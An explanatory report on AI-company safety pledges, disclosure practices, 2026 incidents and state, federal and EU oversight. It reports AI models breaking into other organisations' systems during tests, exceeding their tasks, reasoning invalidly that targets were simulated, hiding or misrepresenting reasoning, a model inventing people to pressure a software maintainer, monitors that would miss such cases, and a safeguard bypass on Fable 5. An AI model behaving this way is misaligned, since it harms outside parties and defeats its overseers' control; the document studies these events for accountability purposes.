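Two other disputes were harder to settle, and nobody had the authority to decide them. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul pledge, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Anthropic had also promised in the Seoul pledge not to deploy a model whose risk it couldn't contain, which is hard to reconcile with the policy it adopted in February 2026. Anthropic could answer that the pledge let each company set and revise its own thresholds.

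### Scoring the companies on what they disclose

A year after the first White House commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done. She found progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but little that would let outsiders hold the companies to account.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani assessed the companies more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

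The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The remaining five must therefore have averaged

(16 × 17%) / 5 ≈ 54%

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so this was one of the more important promises.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had done what it promised. A company that scored zero on security might still have excellent security and a sensible reason to keep the details from thieves. But it could disclose that an outside firm had tested its defences without describing them, so secrecy doesn't fully excuse a zero. A low score on the promise to publish reports on models is direct evidence of a breach, because the company promised public disclosure itself.

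High scores can mislead too. A company can earn points by describing a red-teaming programme, even if readers can't easily tell whether the testers had enough time or whether anyone acted on their findings. OpenAI had the best score in 2025, at 83%, and in 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. One incident doesn't make the score wrong, but it is a reason not to read it as a measure of how safe the company is.

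The scores also don't measure how much the pledge changed what companies did. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to attack GPT-4, and published a report on the results, four months before it signed the White House pledge. Economists could test the effect of Responsible Care because chemical companies had to report their emissions, but AI companies in 2023 had no equivalent requirement. Wang and her colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that outsiders can verify.

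### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

By September 2026, several companies had admitted that models they were testing had hacked into other organizations' systems. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that on 21 September a group of over 20 governments, including Germany's and Canada's, said developers of the leading models should have to test them and submit to outside review. The United States did not join the group and chose a voluntary agreement.

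*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea for the pledge came from a conversation between Meta head Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The two men sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg then sent round a draft, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia gathered support for it. Administration officials reportedly helped with the wording.

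President Trump and six executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a lunch at the White House on 29 September. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House calls the document the Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. It is less than 400 words long and calls for four layers of control at each company.

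The company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and after release, in areas such as computer security and biological and chemical weapons. It must also keep its models from getting into technical systems "in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the auditors and the staff and makes sure the company addresses their findings.

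The auditor's task, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company means to monitor every training run but monitors only half of them, the auditor should catch that. The auditor would have nothing to report if the company had meant to monitor only half.

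None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, and the auditor reports to the board committee, so outside researchers may have less public information for scoring the companies than they had under the 2023 commitments. The companies also did not repeat the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

Some of the companies were already doing part of what they signed. In 2024, for example, OpenAI made a board committee responsible for overseeing safety. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also say that the accord generally covers things companies were already doing. The companies did add a promise to meet regularly and set standards together, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

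More than 30 people attended, and most did not sign. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were there, but neither company joined. Both companies had signed pledges in 2023 and 2024. Both develop their own models, and Microsoft also owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. No company from outside the United States signed. Any developer that stays out could benefit from whatever trust the accord creates without making its commitments.

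### The dates agreed in December

The accord originally had no timetable. In October a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, set up a working group on it. The task force also warned AI companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

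On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. They agreed on these dates:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| **By 31 December 2026** | Set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| **By 31 January 2027** | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to review whether it is keeping to the accord |

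The companies promised only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December will have met the hiring deadline even if it never receives a report.

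The dates also fall in an awkward order. The companies have four weeks to find an auditor, who may then start a month before there are any minimum standards to check. The board committees will probably meet before any auditor has finished. However, the White House says the auditors will "monitor model safety", which sounds broader than checking whether controls work as intended. Such monitoring would require regular access to the models. The companies can choose the narrower reading because they signed the original text.

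### How the three pledges compare

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standard** | The companies and the White House | The companies and two governments, but each company sets its own thresholds | Meta's chief executive drafted the text, and each company sets its own controls |
| **Who checks** | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | The company's staff, an auditor it hires and its board |
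| **What a breach costs** | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity and perhaps the government's displeasure |
| **Who can stop the work** | The company | The company, which promises to stop in extreme cases | The company |

The 2026 pledge is the first of the three to give outsiders a defined role in checking every signatory. In the two-company example, that would raise q, the chance that someone detects a breach. The penalty, P, is still mostly embarrassment, which may be slight if only the board reads the auditor's report.

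### The case for the accord

The companies went from a dinner conversation to a signed accord in about a week, while Congress was at an impasse over AI. Johnson told reporters that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in a report by a House task force, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A detailed law passed when that report came out, less than two years earlier, might have become outdated just as quickly, whereas companies can change their controls in weeks.

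Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered.

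Supporters can also present the accord as a first step towards law. Its text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps", and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Voluntary schemes do sometimes lead to law. American regulators, for example, made the airlines' ground-warning device compulsory after an industry team had chosen it. In offshore oil, however, a voluntary standard became compulsory only after 17 years and a disaster.

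For now the AI accord looks closer to the oil case. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to support "guardrails" on AI. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as "mission accomplished". A later president or Congress may support guardrails, and could then start from a text that six companies have already accepted.

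### The case against it

New Vision reported that the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" Trump says the accord is "morally binding". Barbry thought companies could not ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. Such calls do put pressure on companies, as they did on nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, but the pressure weakens if the public loses interest or the government rules out regulation.

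The accord gives no signatory the right to inspect another, so it is less strict than Musk suggested when he said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Nuclear operators, by contrast, inspect each other's plants through INPO.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead. Companies already face some liability without the accord. Duball reports that OpenAI is defending a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, which the plaintiffs say violated a California law on computer access. A plaintiff might also use a broken public promise as evidence of negligence, so the accord could expose its signatories to more liability than they expected.

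Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to assess an AI company, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditing firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them. It could also accept a narrow assignment that leaves out the main risks, and customers might take its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor from A-LIGN also asks for rules, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

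These two critics' argument is sound, although both work for firms that sell audits, and strict rules on qualifications would keep out some of their cheaper competitors. The Nimrod's independent adviser was little help. The AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and a company that dislikes one auditor's findings can hire another the following year.

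## Whether AI companies look for and disclose bad results

Auditors mostly work from the tests a company has run and the records it has kept. If a company avoids finding out about a danger, its auditor will find little evidence of it, and AI companies have several reasons to avoid finding out.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

If a test reveals that a model has a dangerous ability, a frontier safety framework can require the company to add expensive safeguards. The result can also delay a launch, and a plaintiff may later use it to show that the company knew about the danger.

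Free information doesn't normally hurt a decision-maker, who can always ignore it. But a company that has promised to act on a bad result, or may have to show it to a court, can't ignore it so easily. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a free test would settle the question. Safeguards would remove the danger but cost 50. Without them, a dangerous model has a 30% chance of causing an accident that costs the company 100 and everyone else 1,000. The company's expected costs are

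Testing, and adding safeguards if necessary: 0.2 × 50 = 10

Not testing: 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6

The company saves 4 by not testing and exposes everyone else to an expected loss of 60. A penalty of more than 4 for skipping the test would make testing the cheaper choice, as would heavier liability that made an accident cost the company more than about 167. Courts can sometimes hold a manufacturer liable for dangers it should have known about, even if it didn't know about them.

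A company can avoid a bad result by not running the test, or by running it too briefly to find much. If it does find something, it can leave the result unpublished or discourage its staff from talking about it. When a company reports nothing, outsiders can rarely tell whether it ran the test. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for abilities that could help someone carry out a large biological attack or cyberattack. The other four may have run such tests without reporting them.

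A company can also test a model in a way that makes a bad result unlikely. A report commissioned by the US State Department quoted an expert who believed that one unnamed AI company was training its models to pass tests whose questions the company already knew (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). This is one anonymous expert's judgement, but the report also pointed out that teaching a model to hide a dangerous ability is easier than removing it, so passing a test may be weak evidence that a model is safe.

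### Short tests and late reports

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week before the model's launch that May. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's models were getting days for testing, down from months previously.

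Other companies besides Google also released AI products in 2025 before publishing a safety report, or without one. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool on 2 February and the safety report on 25 February. It released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. When a report is late, customers are already using the model before outsiders can check its safety tests, though the delay doesn't prove that the company skipped them.

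Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did poorly on alignment tests.

### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta's experience with social media shows how a company can come to regret its own research. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal studies that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. One slide from 2019 read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company replied that this applied to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that for most other problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

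Mark Zuckerberg warned at the time that attacking companies for studying their effects would teach them that it was safer not to do the research. He had an interest in saying so, but he was right about the incentive. In October 2023 dozens of American states sued Meta and used its own research as evidence.

In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that after the leak, Meta's lawyers began screening and sometimes suppressing research on children who used its virtual-reality products. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022. Two months later, school districts accused Meta in a court filing of stopping a 2020 study after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That could be true, since participants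 who know they have given something up may report the benefits they expect. But if Meta doubted the method, it could have run a better study.

If leaks and lawsuits punish companies for looking, they will look less, unless someone also requires them to look.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

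Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements within a week of the first report. It is not very reassuring that OpenAI never carried out the threat, because the threat alone could have kept former employees quiet.

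Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some former employees had signed non-disparagement agreements, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and in July 2025 it was still the only one of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's review to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

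Many of the employees quoted in the State Department report believed they would lose influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly, its co-author Jeremie Harris told Perrigo. Their fear is reasonable, and changing exit agreements would not remove it. Kroll and colleagues want companies to go further and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong.

### The incidents of July 2026

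On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, calling this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face had published its own account of the break-in on 16 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The delay may only mean that OpenAI needed that long to trace the attack. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models had also got into some of OpenAI's internal systems.

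According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a rival, asked OpenAI to publish a detailed transcript, and a former board member wanted to see how AI companies use their own models internally. OpenAI indicated that it would release more but didn't say when.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to other organizations' systems in three cases during testing. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also admitted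 that its audits before release had given no warning of this behavior.

The September account added a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, which meant Claude was checking the work of other versions of itself. It found no other case as serious. Anthropic conceded that one of its new monitors would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

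The September account is good evidence that Anthropic was looking for bad news, because companies rarely replace a comfortable explanation with a worse one. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate for at least eight weeks and interview staff, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's published risk assessments list some of their own weaknesses. The August *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, includes the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. But Anthropic chooses what to publish, and nothing requires it to invite METR again.

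### The British test and what followed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in the same month. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system where AI agents were attempting a hacking exercise. The staff stopped the tests within about an hour, and AISI published its findings a week later.

AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went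 beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%).

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It admitted that it hadn't reconsidered these choices quickly enough as models improved, and that nobody was watching the tests live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means.

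On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the model's behaviour. AISI's researchers recreated the exercise as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is being tested. Otherwise a company could dismiss almost any bad test result.

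AISI needs companies' permission to test unreleased models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand, although it had given access to similar American organizations. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might hold back new models. Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI because of American policy, since Washington had restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June. Nothing shows that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its August report. But because companies can deny AISI access, it has a reason to soften its findings.

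### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating far more than these few incidents in September. The total depends heavily on what counts as an incident, and Anthropic's own search found only four serious ones.

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given a misleading version of it. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several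 felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The two dozen anonymous sources may not be representative, since people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. But the companies' leaders have said some of the same things in public. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment posted that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by his chief executive. This openness contrasts sharply with OpenAI's exit agreements, although it is easier for an employee to repeat the chief executive's warning than to contradict him.

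### Comparing companies' disclosure

The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers led by a team at Stanford University, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each discloses about its main model, such as its training data, risks and how people use it. The researchers asked the companies for the information and searched public sources when a company didn't supply it. The average score was 40, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

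The fall is partly due to changes in the indicators and the companies covered, so it doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. Companies also earn credit in the index for disclosing information whether or not it reflects badly on them. A company could publish hundreds of pages about its model, leave out its worst test result, and still score well.

### Duties to report and protection for staff

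Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in a June 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. California addressed this gap in SB 53, signed in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act that December.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
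|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Time limit for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Who writes the standard** | Each large developer, which must publish its own safety framework and follow it | Each large developer, which must publish its own safety framework and follow it |
| **Who checks** | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general enforces the law | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
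| **What a breach costs** | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later breaches |
| **Who can stop the work** | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law |
| **Protection for staff** | Specific rules for staff who handle serious risks | The state's general whistleblower law |

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, even if the work is legal. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The company can't punish these employees or bind them by contract to keep quiet. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell anyone who reports a concern,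 each month, what they are doing about it.

Other employees have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. SB 53 does not protect anyone for talking to the press, so it would not have helped Mills's sources.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and the worst deception in the British test was aimed at a stranger, so the companies may not have had to report either. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models fits such cases better because it calls for companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

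Large developers must also send California a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This gives the state, but not the public, some of what the former OpenAI board member asked for.

Nobody outside the government can yet judge how well SB 53 works. Incident reports and employees' complaints are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will not publish its first anonymized summaries until 2027.

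### A confidential system for near misses

Most of the incidents that SB 53 leaves out are near misses, which pilots can report to NASA's confidential system. An AI version would need a body that can't punish anyone, a promise not to use reports against the people who file them, and a way to warn other companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI discovered within weeks of each other that hacking tests could reach real targets. If one of them had learned this earlier and told the others, they could have checked their own tests.

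The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. But the Forum belongs to the companies, and an employee can't use it to report a problem that managers would rather ignore.

Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. NASA receives thousands of reports a month from pilots at many airlines. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a few details could reveal which one had the problem, and the body receiving reports might have to publish only general warnings. Pilots also usually know when they have had a narrow escape, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. A reporting system for AI would therefore depend on companies searching their own records.

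## Government powers over frontier AI in 2026

A confidential reporting system would need the companies' cooperation, but governments now have some powers over frontier AI that don't require it. The European Commission can fine a developer and restrict its models, and California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own published safety policy. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law, which was not designed for this purpose, to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

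### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers of these models must test them, including by deliberately attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

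The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025, provides much of the detail. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework and sends it to the Commission's AI Office. The company also decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable and agrees to proceed with a model only if its risk is within that level. Anthropic signed the code, so it still has a commitment in Europe similar to the one it dropped from its own policy in February 2026, although Anthropic sets the acceptable level itself.

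Companies can choose whether to sign the code and can leave it at any time, but they must obey the Act either way. OpenAI and Google also signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act backs the code much as the NRC's authority backs INPO.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic kept up its reported revenue for the second quarter of 2026 for a whole year, the maximum would be about

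0.03 × 4 × $11.5 billion ≈ $1.4 billion

That is large enough to affect a launch decision. But the Commission can only keep a model off the European market. It can't stop a company from training or using the model in the United States.

### The first investigations and the research exemption

The Commission's first test concerns the 2026 hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It wanted to know, among other things, whether the models had breached any organizations based in the EU.

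*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests when the incidents happened. Bloomberg's sources gave the opposing argument that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

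The Act's text partly supports both sides. It requires developers to assess systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as planned trials outside a laboratory, and these companies had meant to keep their models in a simulation. The Commission has a better case for any model that was already on sale when it misbehaved. The companies may also have an argument about timing, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission could fine anyone.

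If the exemption applies, the Act will protect Europeans from released models but not from a model that escapes while a company is testing it.

### State laws that hold companies to their own policies

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework. It must cover, among other things, how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they will do about that risk, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect the model's weights. The framework must also cover models that only their staff use. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027.

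The laws largely let each company decide what its policy says but require the company to follow it. When Anthropic admitted in 2024 to finishing some tests three days late, it risked only embarrassment. If a company now misses a deadline in the framework it published under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The law has in effect turned a voluntary mechanism into a structural one, although the company can still rewrite the policy at any time if it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

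The fine is small for companies of this size. At its second-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. New York can seek up to $3 million for later breaches, which is about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue. Fines this small would do little to deter a developer that could gain weeks on a rival by cutting its tests short. A public finding that the developer had broken its own safety policy might cost it more, particularly if it was later sued over an accident.

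### Do enforceable policies become weaker?

If two companies each test a model for four weeks, a company that promised six weeks in its framework has broken the law, while one that promised "appropriate" testing probably hasn't, although both took the same care. A lawyer at either company would therefore recommend promising "appropriate" testing.

There is some evidence that companies respond this way. Anthropic uses separate documents to comply with the laws and keeps its more ambitious goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it also dropped its promise to pause. The timing is weak evidence, since the promise was in the voluntary policy and Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping it.

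SB 53 limits the problem in two ways. A company must address every required subject, so readers can at least see where its answer is vague. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban could apply to voluntary policies too, so a company that puts its bold promises in a separate document may still break the law if it falsely says it is keeping them.

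SaferAI scored companies' frameworks the month before SB 53 took effect. Scoring the frameworks again on the same criteria would be a fair test of whether the law has weakened them, although competition could also weaken them.

A legal minimum would be a more direct solution. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have avoided the ban by writing a vague policy. Lawmakers dropped the ban when they agreed on changes with the governor, and brought the law closer to California's.

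### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a national law that would override many state AI laws.

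An executive order can't repeal a state law. A court would have to strike down SB 53, or Congress would have to override it, and Congress was still deadlocked over AI in September 2026. Federal attempts to block state laws may still weaken enforcement, because state officials who expect a federal lawsuit have a reason to be cautious. If Congress did override the state laws without setting comparable duties, large developers would be free to break their published policies again, at least under American law.

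### The June order on early access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to devise a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses this test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the public release may come later still.

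The order describes all this as voluntary and rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a major developer could decline to take part and that 30 days might not be enough to find the risks. Coverage also depends only on a model's hacking ability, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or had deceived its developer.

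### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners working on computer security. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required it to have a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both from everyone. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

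The government and Anthropic disagree about what Fable had done. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to the privacy association IAPP, a White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code.

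If Anthropic's comparison is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government has not published its own evidence. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to all foreign nationals everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released". Fable's users send it questions and get answers, but never see the weights or the code. The department has traditionally treated similar cloud services as outside its export rules.

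The government could respond that a rival can acquire some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on millions of Fable's answers. Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That argument is stronger for dangerous answers than for the model's answers in general.

On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he could reimpose the controls if it didn't. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique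 more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often.

The government got a released model changed in under three weeks, which is more power over an AI company than any voluntary pledge has given an outsider.

### Licensing in practice

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while its rival's models were offline. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes the company saying such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

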